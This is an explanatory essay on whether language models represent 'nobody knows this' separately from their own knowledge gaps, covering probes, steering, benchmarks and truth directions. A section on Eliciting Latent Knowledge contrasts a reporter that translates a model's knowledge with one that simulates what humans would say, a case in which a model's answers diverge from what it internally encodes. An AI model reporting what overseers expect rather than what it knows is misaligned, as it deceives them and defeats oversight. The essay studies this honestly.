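# Do language models represent what nobody knows separately from what they themselves do not know?

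## The question, and how a model's internal states are read

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing and then train it further to hold a conversation, which produces the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. Such a system lacks the answers to some questions. No historian, archive or better model can supply the day of the year on which the Greek mathematician Euclid was born, because no surviving record gives it. The greatest depth of some small lake in Finland may well be in a printed survey, but the model's training text may not have included that survey, or may have included it once without leaving a usable trace in the model.

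"I don't know" would be a true reply to either question, but readers need different replies to decide what to do next. If the model says "nobody knows", it makes sense to stop looking. If it says "I can't tell you, but a survey of lakes would", the reader can find the figure in ten minutes at a library. If the model swapped these replies, the reader would give up on a figure that is easy to find, or spend an afternoon looking for a birthday that no document contains.

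Euclid's birthday is a case of collective ignorance, since nobody knows it and no public record contains it. The lake is a gap in the model's own knowledge, since someone knows the answer but this model cannot produce it. Here, a model "knows" an answer if it can produce it. If a model declines to answer both questions, which researchers call abstention, its replies reveal little about what happened inside it. Both refusals could come from one internal signal meaning "no answer available", or each could have its own.

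Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, raise the same issue for three related cases: a maths problem may omit a quantity, a passage may lack the fact that a question asks about, or nobody may know the answer. The model should abstain in all three, but its internal states in these cases may have little in common. They do not include the case where a question is well posed and has a known answer, but the model does not know it.

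### From text to hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) works mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, which has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each.

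Each layer does two things, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector and do not overwrite it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

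Information that an early layer adds can therefore remain available to later layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into one score per vocabulary item, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The last token of the prompt is often the most useful place to look for questions about ignorance, because the model can attend to the whole question there and has not yet written any of the answer. Kazei saves 29 hidden states per question at this token, one for the input and one after each layer. Later tokens are less informative than they seem, because their hidden states can reflect what the model has already written. For example, a classifier can detect a refusal from the hidden state just after "I'm sorry", but the refusal is already evident from those words.

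Language models are trained in stages, which affects how their internal signals can be interpreted. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. This produces a base model, and further training on conversations turns it into an assistant. Developers may also teach refusals at this later stage. Kazei notes that for its Llama 3 models, Meta generated refusals to questions that the model had answered confidently and wrongly. A signal already present in a base model cannot have come from such refusal training. An assistant's refusals are harder to interpret because they may depend on a signal of missing knowledge, or on a resemblance between the question and the examples that taught it to refuse.

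### Probes and directions

Researchers train a probe to test whether a hidden state encodes "nobody knows this", because a person can't tell by looking at its 2,048 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the hidden state as input and predicts some property of the question. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it.

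The usual probe for a yes-or-no property is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The h's are the numbers in the hidden state, d is how many there are, the w's are weights and b is a constant. For a toy hidden state of three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), with weights (1, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.6, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and the sigmoid turns 1.0 into about 0.73. To get real weights, a researcher runs the model on several hundred labelled questions, stores the hidden states, and fits the weights by logistic regression so that p is high for one label and low for the other. The researcher then tests the probe on questions held back from the fitting.

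The held-back questions are essential because a probe with thousands of weights and only hundreds of examples can fit almost any labels. To reduce this risk, Kazei first compresses each hidden state to 16 numbers. Another check, which Li and Kim (2026) use in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, is to refit the probe on shuffled labels to see how much of its apparent success comes from the procedure alone. Trying 29 layers and reporting only the best one also biases the result slightly upwards, even when there is nothing to find.

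The weights of a linear probe define a direction, a line in the space of hidden states along which the property varies. A simpler way to get a direction is to take the average hidden state of all questions with the property and subtract the average of those without it. This is called the difference-of-means direction. It also works as a probe if the overall average is first subtracted from every hidden state. A state then counts as a yes if it points along the direction and a no if it points against it.

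*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why the two methods can give different directions. On a flat map of hidden states, true statements might lie east of false ones, while statements about more famous subjects lie further north-east, with fame unrelated to truth. Logistic regression is fitted to separate true from false as cleanly as possible, so its weights would point towards the south-east, where differences in fame cancel out. The difference of means would point due east, because fame averages out. The south-east direction may sort these statements better, but the eastward one better describes where truth lies. Two studies can therefore report different directions for the same property in the same model without either being mistaken.

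Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about a model's direction for some property is well defined only if it states the model, the place in the model, the property and the dataset. The claim that models have a direction for unanswerable questions is too loose to test until it specifies, for example, one model, layer 20 and two benchmarks.

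### Scoring a probe

Accuracy can mislead when one label is common. If nine questions in ten have answers, a probe that always predicts "answerable" is right 90% of the time without detecting anything. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

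Suppose that a probe for "nobody knows this" gives six questions the following invented scores.

| Question | Does anyone know? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| On which day of the year was Euclid born? | No | 0.9 |
| What did the builders of Stonehenge sing? | No | 0.7 |
| How deep is a certain small Finnish lake? | Yes | 0.6 |
| Who painted the great bull at Lascaux? | No | 0.4 |
| Who wrote *Don Quixote*? | Yes | 0.3 |
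| What is the capital of Peru? | Yes | 0.2 |

Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The Euclid and Stonehenge questions each score higher than all three negatives. The Lascaux question scores higher than two of them but lower than the lake question. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. A tie would have counted as half. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe classifies only four of the six questions correctly. The two results differ because the AUROC depends on the order of the scores and not on the cut-off.

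The one pair the probe ranks wrongly matters most here because it includes the lake question, which falls in a gap in the model's own knowledge. Against that question alone, the probe ranks two of the three pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.67. The *Don Quixote* and Peru questions are easy negatives, since almost any model can answer them. A high AUROC between unanswerable questions and easy trivia is therefore weak evidence that a model represents collective ignorance. The probe may be detecting that the model cannot answer, which is also true of the lake question.

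### Transfer and wording

A transfer test helps show what a probe has learned to detect. A researcher trains the probe on one dataset and scores it on another without refitting. If a single signal covered both types of ignorance, a probe trained on the model's own gaps should also rank questions that nobody can answer above ordinary ones. Poor transfer would suggest separate signals, but only if the probe still works on a second dataset of the type it was trained on. Otherwise, it may have learned only the quirks of the first dataset. Kamiński and colleagues guard against this by using two datasets for each reason that a question may lack an answer. A transfer score well below 0.5 means that the probe's direction carries information about the new dataset but ranks its questions in reverse.

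The quirks are often in the wording. Benchmarks of questions with no known answer tend to combine newly written questions of that kind with answerable ones from existing trivia collections. The trivia questions are full of names and dates, while the new ones often use phrases like "the meaning of life". A probe can then score very well by distinguishing the two styles, and its score would not be evidence that the model represents ignorance.

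The standard control for wording is a second classifier that uses only the words of the question. A common version, TF-IDF, counts the words in each question and gives more weight to rare ones. The words alone do not explain the probe's lead over this classifier. Kazei compares each probe with the strongest of four such baselines, which use cues like question length and any year the question mentions. The year matters because a question about 2025 may concern events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end.

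Researchers can also remove the suspect cue from the hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a regression to predict each number in the hidden state from the prompt's length, then gives the probe only what is left over. Kamiński and colleagues apply the same idea to word counts. Subtracting everything that words predict may also remove some of the real signal, because a model has only the words to tell it that a question has no answer. A cleaner design uses pairs of near-identical items, one answerable and one not, so that word counts do little to distinguish them.

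The same question can expose a gap in one model's knowledge and be easy for another, so its wording alone cannot determine the label for both models.

### From decodable to used

A probe that passes all these checks shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the hidden state. It does not show whether the model's later layers use the property, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher fits the probe after the model's training ends, and the model's output plays no part in the fitting. A hidden state might separate the Euclid question from the lake question perfectly while the replies to both depend on something else.

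To test for use, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

h → h + αd

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Removal deletes whatever part of the state lies along the direction. For a d of length one, the formula is:

h → h − (h·d)d

The term h·d measures how far the state extends along d. If d is (1, 0), removing that component turns the state (3, 4) into (0, 4). A researcher can make the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can write along d.

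A direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild hidden states as sums of directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many of them at once. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a direction and an activation, a number that is zero for most tokens and positive for a few. Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels. Researchers name a latent afterwards by looking at the text on which it becomes active, so a name like "unknown person" is a human interpretation. The rebuilt state is only approximate, and the dictionary may miss a property that is present in the original hidden state.

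Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, steer with latents of this sort, and their set-up illustrates two problems that can affect any steering experiment. First, a large enough change in any direction may disturb a model's answers, so they repeat each intervention with ten randomly chosen latents. Second, they steer with a strength of around twice the length of the hidden state, and ordinary questions may never produce a state so far from its usual range. A change in behaviour there shows what the direction can do, but not what it normally does.

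A successful push does not show what the direction represents. A direction that turns answers into refusals might carry information about missing knowledge, or it might only make the model more likely to begin with "I'm sorry". The strongest evidence that the model represents the two types of ignorance separately would be if removing one direction changed the reply about Euclid but not the reply about the lake, and removing another did the reverse.

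## Two kinds of ignorance defined, with hard cases

An experiment of that sort needs many questions like the one about Euclid and many like the one about the lake, and the researcher has to sort them correctly first. A question is a case of collective ignorance on a given date if it has a correct answer that no person or public record has on that date. It is one of a model's own gaps if some person or record has the answer but the model cannot produce it from what it has learned. A model that finds the depth of the lake by searching the web still has the gap, because the answer did not come from what it had learned.

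Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, separates facts that nobody does know from facts that nobody can know. Collective ignorance covers both.

The definitions apply to questions, not facts. One reason, given in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know* (Wilholt, 2020), is that people cannot point to the fact they are missing but can state the question it would answer. One missing fact can leave two questions open. If Sue and Sally are married to each other and Tom does not know this, he knows neither whom Sue is married to nor whom Sally is married to.

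*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, puts nearly the same distinction into symbols. Let k be a piece of knowledge and Q_k the set of question-and-answer pairs (q, a) that express it. A model with parameters θ gives each answer a probability P_θ(a | q), and the answer counts as the model's own if that probability exceeds a threshold ε. Then k is

- a model-specific unknown if Q_k is not empty and P_θ(a | q) < ε for every pair in it;
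- a model-agnostic unknown if Q_k is empty, because people have no answer to pair with the question.

The condition covers every pair because a model may fail on "How deep is the lake?" and still complete "The lake's greatest depth is" correctly, in which case it has the knowledge and failed only because of the phrasing. A researcher can try only some phrasings, so the label "own gap" always rests on a sample. The formulas also have two flaws. They contain no date, and they draw k from the set of things that people know, so strictly nothing could be a model-agnostic unknown. Letting k range over all facts, known or not, fixes the second flaw.

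### Four combinations

People either have an answer or lack it, and so does the model.

| | The model can produce the answer | The model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knows | Who wrote *Don Quixote*? | How deep is a certain small Finnish lake? |
| Nobody knows | Is there a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture? (just before a model found one) | On which day of the year was Euclid born? |

The lower left cell was nearly empty until recently. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) mention in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that people have used language models to find counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. A model that could find one knew something, in the sense used here, that no person did. Questions soon move from this cell to the top row, once somebody reads and checks the output. A lucky guess does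 not count as knowing, because a model that names a random day has a 1-in-365 chance of naming Euclid's birthday, far below any sensible ε.

Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary, popularised a better-known table of "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", which instead crosses what people understand with what they are aware of. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) use Rumsfeld's table to build a benchmark of known-unknown questions, such as the number of planets in the universe. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* counts both model-specific and model-agnostic unknowns as known unknowns, so the lake and Euclid's birthday would go in the same box.

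### Lacking an answer and registering the lack

A model can lack an answer without anything in its hidden states indicating that it lacks one. Christopher Columbus did not know the distance from the Canary Islands to Japan, which was almost five times what he believed, and he was not aware of his ignorance. For Wilholt, people are consciously ignorant about a question only if they understand it, do not know a correct answer, believe that they do not know one, and are right in thinking that there is one. Columbus did not meet the third condition, because he thought he knew the distance. When a model confidently gives a wrong depth for the lake, we cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model is in the same position or whether its hidden states contain a signal of failed recall that does not affect the reply.

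A model may contain a signal that a question has no answer and still answer it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, study questions that break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes answer 0. In 11 models, a single direction separated impossible maths and code questions from answerable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.94, before the model had written anything. That direction was almost at right angles to the one behind refusals of harmful requests, with a mean cosine of 0.087, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. Tests of replies alone would miss such a signal. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, score only replies, so they make no claim about what a model represents internally.

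Collective ignorance can also become a model's own ignorance without any change in the model. If an archaeologist found a papyrus tomorrow that gave Euclid's birthday, the date would go from something nobody knows to something people know but existing models don't. At best, a hidden state can reflect what the training text implied about human knowledge up to the cutoff.

### Why a model might store the two differently

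The main argument for separate signals starts from where the evidence for each kind of ignorance comes from:

1. Authors state in writing that some things are unknown. Biographers of Euclid write that no record of the birth survives, and mathematicians publish lists of open problems.
2. A model can therefore learn that nobody knows the answer to a question, and recall this as it recalls any other fact.
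3. Nobody has written down what this particular model failed to learn.
4. The model must therefore compute an own gap when the question arrives, from how its recall goes.
5. Recalling a fact and checking on recall are different computations, so they probably leave different traces in the hidden states.

Something similar seems to happen in people. In six experiments, Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997, *Knowing That You Don't Know*) asked readers questions about short narratives. In some conditions, readers said "don't know" faster when the narrative gave no information about the answer than when it explicitly stated that something was unknown. The speed of the "no information" replies was related to how familiar the question was, which fits a quick check of memory. This is only suggestive for language models, because they put every token through the same number of layers.

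The argument is weakest where it relies on written statements of ignorance, because people write down only a small fraction of the things nobody knows. Wilholt admits to not knowing how many pebbles cover the roof of Bielefeld University's main building, and expects that nobody ever will. Probably no one had written before that this number was unknown, but any reader would have guessed it from a sense of what people bother to count. A model could make the same guess, in which case it would compute collective ignorance from the content of the question rather than recall it. Whether this would produce the same signal as a remembered "nobody knows" is an open question.

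Failed recall can also be evidence of collective ignorance. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, interviewed someone who was certain they had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon because they would have remembered it. They also asked 14 students to rate the likelihood of various events in a character's life from −5 to +5. The mean rating was 1.26 when the students had only background information, and −0.78 when they also read that the character could not remember the event. With this added information, the mean was −1.46 if the character was an expert on the subject and −0.10 if the character was a novice. A model could similarly infer that Euclid's birthday is probably not on record, because it has learned a lot about Euclid and no birthday comes up. Its signal for collective ignorance would then be partly built from its signal for a gap in its own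 knowledge, and the two would be hard to separate on subjects it has learned well.

Even a written statement that nobody knows something is less reliable than it seems. Yudkowsky, Davis and Nesov argue in *No One Knows What Science Doesn't Know* that no person or small team can review everything others have found, so it is hard to establish that science lacks an answer. Wilholt admits not knowing whether anyone else knows the answers to the pebbles question and several scientific puzzles. A model that recalls neither an answer nor a statement that the answer is unknown is in a similar position, and a probe with only two labels cannot label that state separately.

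The premise that nobody has written down a model's gaps holds for pretraining text, most of which is older than the model. It is less true of later training. For example, Meta produced a partial list of its Llama 3 models' gaps when it generated refusals to questions they had got wrong. Any such list covers only a sample, so the model needs some cue to extend the lesson to other questions. That cue could be the obscurity of the fact rather than whether the model recalls it, since *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that one model's unknown facts predict another's with a precision of 0.76 to 0.99.

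The argument depends on its last step, from different computations to different traces. One objection is that assistant training teaches a single phrase for both kinds of ignorance. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) describes three models that replied "the answer is unknown" when asked for the passenger capacity of a Singapore Airlines aircraft family, although that figure is on record. Such training could make the representations of the two kinds of ignorance more similar in the layers that prepare the reply. It would not necessarily erase a difference in earlier layers, and a base model has not had this training.

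A deeper objection is that one signal might be enough for both kinds of ignorance. Until recently, models knew almost nothing that people did not. A signal meaning "no answer available" would be active for both Euclid and the lake, and it would rarely be wrong.

Pretraining gives a model some incentive to distinguish what nobody knows from what it does not know itself, because the two cases call for different next words. "The exact date of Euclid's birth is" is likely to be followed by "unknown", while "The greatest depth of the lake is" is likely to be followed by a number, even if the model does not know which. A model with a single signal for both kinds of ignorance would predict "unknown" too often for lakes. The incentive may be small, though, because such sentences are rare and their wording often shows which case applies.

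### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning divides uncertainty into two kinds that do not match these two. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity that a model cannot resolve, such as the next roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) gives "What is the capital of this country?" as an aleatoric case, since even a perfect model could not tell which country the user meant. Gaps in the training data, as in the lake example, are epistemic. But Euclid's birthday, which nobody knows, is epistemic too, because it was a particular day and a papyrus could settle it.

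The standard formula can give a different result. Liang and colleagues write the total uncertainty about an output y, given an input x, as a sum:

H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

H is entropy, a measure of spread, here in bits. E is the average over the parameter settings θ that are plausible given the training data. Averaging the entropy over these settings gives the first term, which is the aleatoric part. The second term, the mutual information I, is the epistemic part and measures how far the settings disagree.

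Suppose two model settings are equally plausible, and one gives probability 1 to a lake being 10 metres deep while the other gives probability 1 to 20 metres. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average has one bit, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. Now suppose every plausible setting gives each of 365 days the same probability of being Euclid's birthday. Each prediction has about 8.5 bits of entropy and the predictions are identical, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, even though the date is a fixed fact. If every setting instead gives the reply "nobody knows" with probability 1, the epistemic and aleatoric terms are both zero, because the formula measures uncertainty about the output, which is certain here.

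Liang and colleagues also stress that the boundary depends on the context a researcher fixes. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may become separable when the researcher adds a second. Likewise, doubt about Euclid's birthday is irreducible given all the text that exists today, but newly discovered text could reduce it. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* links epistemic uncertainty to what a model's parameters lack and aleatoric uncertainty to problems like ambiguous prompts, so neither term refers specifically to what people do not know.

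### Questions with no answer to find

Benchmarks often mix questions whose answers nobody knows with questions that lack an answer for other reasons. Amayuelas and colleagues had crowd workers write 3,437 known-unknown questions in six categories, and only one category clearly fits the definition of collective ignorance used here.

| Category | Share | Example, paraphrased | Collective ignorance? |
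|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved problem | 12.7% | Can one physical theory explain everything? | Yes |
| Future | 19.2% | Which stock will do best over ten years? | No, there is no fact yet |
| Controversial | 19.7% | How would you describe happiness? | No, this is a matter of taste |
| Ambiguous | 16.8% | How much does a watermelon weigh? | No, the watermelon is unspecified |
| Counterfactual | 16.5% | What if the US had lost its war of independence? | Doubtful, there may be no correct answer |
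| False assumption | 15.1% | Who would host the Olympics if Detroit had not won them? | No, Detroit did not win them |

A probe trained on the whole set could score well mostly by detecting the future tense, matters of taste and hypothetical scenarios, since only one question in eight is about an unsolved problem. Du and Hu likewise warn against merging formal impossibility, missing evidence and false premises into one category, since each has its own standard for what makes a question unanswerable.

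False premises can be hard to spot for people who share the beliefs of their period. Wilholt gives the example of asking why yellow bile causes warm diseases while phlegm causes cold ones. Modern readers can't answer this, but that isn't ignorance, because the question has no correct answer. The continuum hypothesis, which *In what ways can we can fail to answer a question?* lists, is a different sort of case. It is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians know this, so "nobody knows" would be a poor reply to someone who asks whether those axioms settle it.

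A secret, such as a stranger's bank PIN, is an own gap by definition because somebody knows it, but no amount of public text would close that gap. Secrets are like the lake because someone has the answer, and they are like Euclid's birthday because no training text contains it. If a probe grouped secrets with Euclid's birthday, it might be detecting that no written answer exists rather than that nobody knows the answer.

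### Hard cases

**A question nobody has asked.** Wilholt uses the term "opaque ignorance" for what people do not know that they do not know. People in the Stone Age were as ignorant as anyone today of exactly how clouds contribute to the climate, but they could not have asked about it. The question of how many sneezes there were in Lisbon on 3 March 1702 has a correct answer that nobody knows, so it is a case of collective ignorance even if nobody ever asks it. A model would have to infer that the number is unknown, because it could not recall this.

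Nobody may ever have calculated the product of two particular eight-digit numbers. Read literally, the definition also counts this as collective ignorance, even though a calculator would give the answer in a second. To exclude such cases, an answer must count as available if a routine calculation from public information would produce it, though the line between routine calculation and research is not sharp.

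**An invented person.** Suppose a user makes up a Belgian botanist and asks what year the botanist was born. The question has no correct answer, so this is neither collective ignorance nor a gap in the model's own knowledge. But the model may process the name just as it would that of a real but obscure botanist, and a signal based on failed recall should respond to both. Şenol and colleagues' benchmark includes invented entities, obscure facts, events after the cutoff and values withheld from a document. They describe all of these as having determinate answers that the model cannot reach, which is wrong for the invented entities. Whether the botanist is invented or just obscure, a safe reply is that the model has no information about such a botanist, who may not exist.

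**A fact published after the training cutoff.** Suppose divers establish why a famous ship sank and publish the cause a month after a model's cutoff. The question is now an own gap, but the training text contains many statements that nobody knows the cause, all correct when written. A model that recalls them accurately will make an outdated claim, as it would about a mathematical problem solved after the cutoff. It has no information that could correct the claim, so it can at most reply that the cause was unknown when its training data ended. The score of a football match played that same month is different, because the model has no settled statement of ignorance to recall and can rely only on the date and its lack of any memory of the score.

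One hard case is something people wrongly believe they know. If every atlas gives the same wrong height for a mountain, and no person or record has the correct one, this is collective ignorance. But the model can't detect it from a remembered statement or a failure of recall, because nobody has written that the height is unknown and the model easily recalls the atlas figure. Benchmark writers would also trust the atlases and label the question answerable. A probe for "nobody knows this" can therefore detect, at best, what people recognise as unknown.

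## Truth directions and statements that nobody can verify

The same doubt arises for a better-studied kind of probe that classifies statements as true or false. Researchers fit these probes to labels that people supply, so a successful probe may detect truth or only what people accept as true. The difference hardly matters for a statement about the capital of Peru, but it matters more for "Euclid was born on 3 March", which is either true or false even though nobody can label it.

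### Learning truth from labels

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early truth probe, a small neural network trained to predict from a model's hidden state whether a statement was true. Their dataset had 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom", and about half were false. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that Azaria and Mitchell used two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B, tried five layers of each, and always tested the probe on a topic left out of its training.

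Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got accuracies of 69% to 97% on topics left out of training. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the last layer, accuracy on scientific facts fell from 83% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Even after they added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy did not exceed 60% at any layer. They concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

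Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offer an explanation, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes as its starting point. In their account truth has two directions, a general one, t_G, and one that flips when a statement is negated, t_P:

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. True and false plain statements differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained on them learns that combined direction. Negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and t_P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones, which would produce accuracies below 50%. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements makes t_P cancel out.

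Marks and Tegmark also found that it helps to train on statements together with their opposites. They used simple templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and facts that their Llama 2 models very probably knew. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Wording does not explain this result, since in a later check, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier trained on the words of the same comparisons scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, while the probes scored 0.97. Probes trained on one kind of comparison and tested on the other did much worse, scoring 0.07 for the 13-billion model and 0.55 for the 70-billion model.

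Plausibility is a harder alternative explanation to rule out, because true sentences also tend to be probable. Marks and Tegmark used negation to separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. They also trained probes on text that states no facts and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability conflict, so the models must encode something about truth beyond plausibility.

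The steering results are less clear-cut. Adding a truth direction to the 13-billion-parameter model's hidden states moved its verdict on false Spanish statements 85% of the way to its usual verdict on true ones, but adding a direction from the likely-or-unlikely text moved it 70% of the way. Truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, so this experiment could not separate them.

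None of these datasets was meant to contain statements whose truth the model doesn't know. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that in small models, as the share of facts a model cannot produce grows, a single truth axis falls further behind a probe that can use the whole hidden state. Gaps in a model's knowledge thus seem to weaken the truth signal along that axis. Whether they also produce a distinct signal is a separate question.

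### Learning truth without labels

If labels carry human opinion into a probe, one remedy is to train the probe without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a way to do this. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the answer word itself gives less away. It then fits a probe p that makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

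L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The term with the minimum is the confidence term, which is zero when one of the probabilities is zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the confidence term, a probe could give 0.5 to every answer and have zero loss.

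Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on five models, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt. This didn't affect most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1% before the change and 83.8% after it. This was early evidence that a probe can recover the correct answer when a model's output is wrong.

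When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations, accuracy was only 50% to 57%, although the loss was close to zero. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It was detecting the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this but did not. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying weakness of CCS, which finds whichever feature stands out most after the effect of the answer words is removed, even if that feature is not knowledge.

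The CCS loss also penalizes uncertainty, even on questions that nobody can answer. Consider the question "Was Euclid born in the first half of the year?" The reasonable probabilities are about 0.5 for each answer, which give a loss of 0.25, the highest possible for a consistent pair. A probe that assigns 0.99 to one answer and 0.01 to the other has a loss of only 0.0001, whichever answer it favors.

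### What people would say and what the model knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described the general problem before most of this work began. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predictor's internal states would reflect this even if the picture looked normal. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from those internal states. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

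Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training data cannot favour the direct translator. Any mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, which would copy it. The two reporters give different answers when the theft is too clever for people to notice, and no reliable labels exist for those cases.

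A truth probe is a very simple reporter, so it can pick out "what people would say" only if the model already encodes this, which a model trained on human writing is likely to do. Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that would fit the usual labels as well as truth does, including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". The table applies the distinction to some earlier examples.

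| Statement | An informed person's verdict | What the model's knowledge supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lima is the capital of Peru. | True | True |
| The mountain has the height that every atlas wrongly gives. | True | True |
| The small Finnish lake is 20 metres deep, as a survey found. | True, after a visit to the library | Neither true nor false |
| Euclid was born on 3 March. | Nobody can say | Neither true nor false |
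| This formula refutes an open conjecture, as the model has worked out. | Nobody can say yet | True |

The lake example seems to separate the columns, and it has a label. But a model that never learned the lake's depth cannot simulate a person who has looked it up, so neither kind of reporter could give the right answer. The two reporters disagree only on the formula, which has no label. A probe for "nobody knows this" has the same ambiguity. It could detect either what people would say about a question or that the model has no answer, and the two give the same result for Euclid's birthday.

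Questions without known answers might still help by penalizing a CCS probe that detects only whether people believe a statement. People believe neither that Euclid was born in the first half of the year nor that he was not, so that probe would give both statements probabilities near zero, and the consistency term would be near 1, its maximum. Such questions would not penalize a probe that detects which way people lean, since its two probabilities can add up to 1.

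### Tests of truth against belief

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of their times. For each, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin, and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They trained the probe on Marks and Tegmark's data and rescaled its scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1.

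Training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these people changed its answers thoroughly but raised the probe's score for the once-believed falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43. The score therefore does not simply follow the beliefs of whoever the model is pretending to be. Before the training, these falsehoods must have scored about 0.38, well above the average false statement, perhaps because people once believed them or because of their topics. The experiment cannot separate truth from present-day belief, because it uses today's consensus to decide which statements are false.

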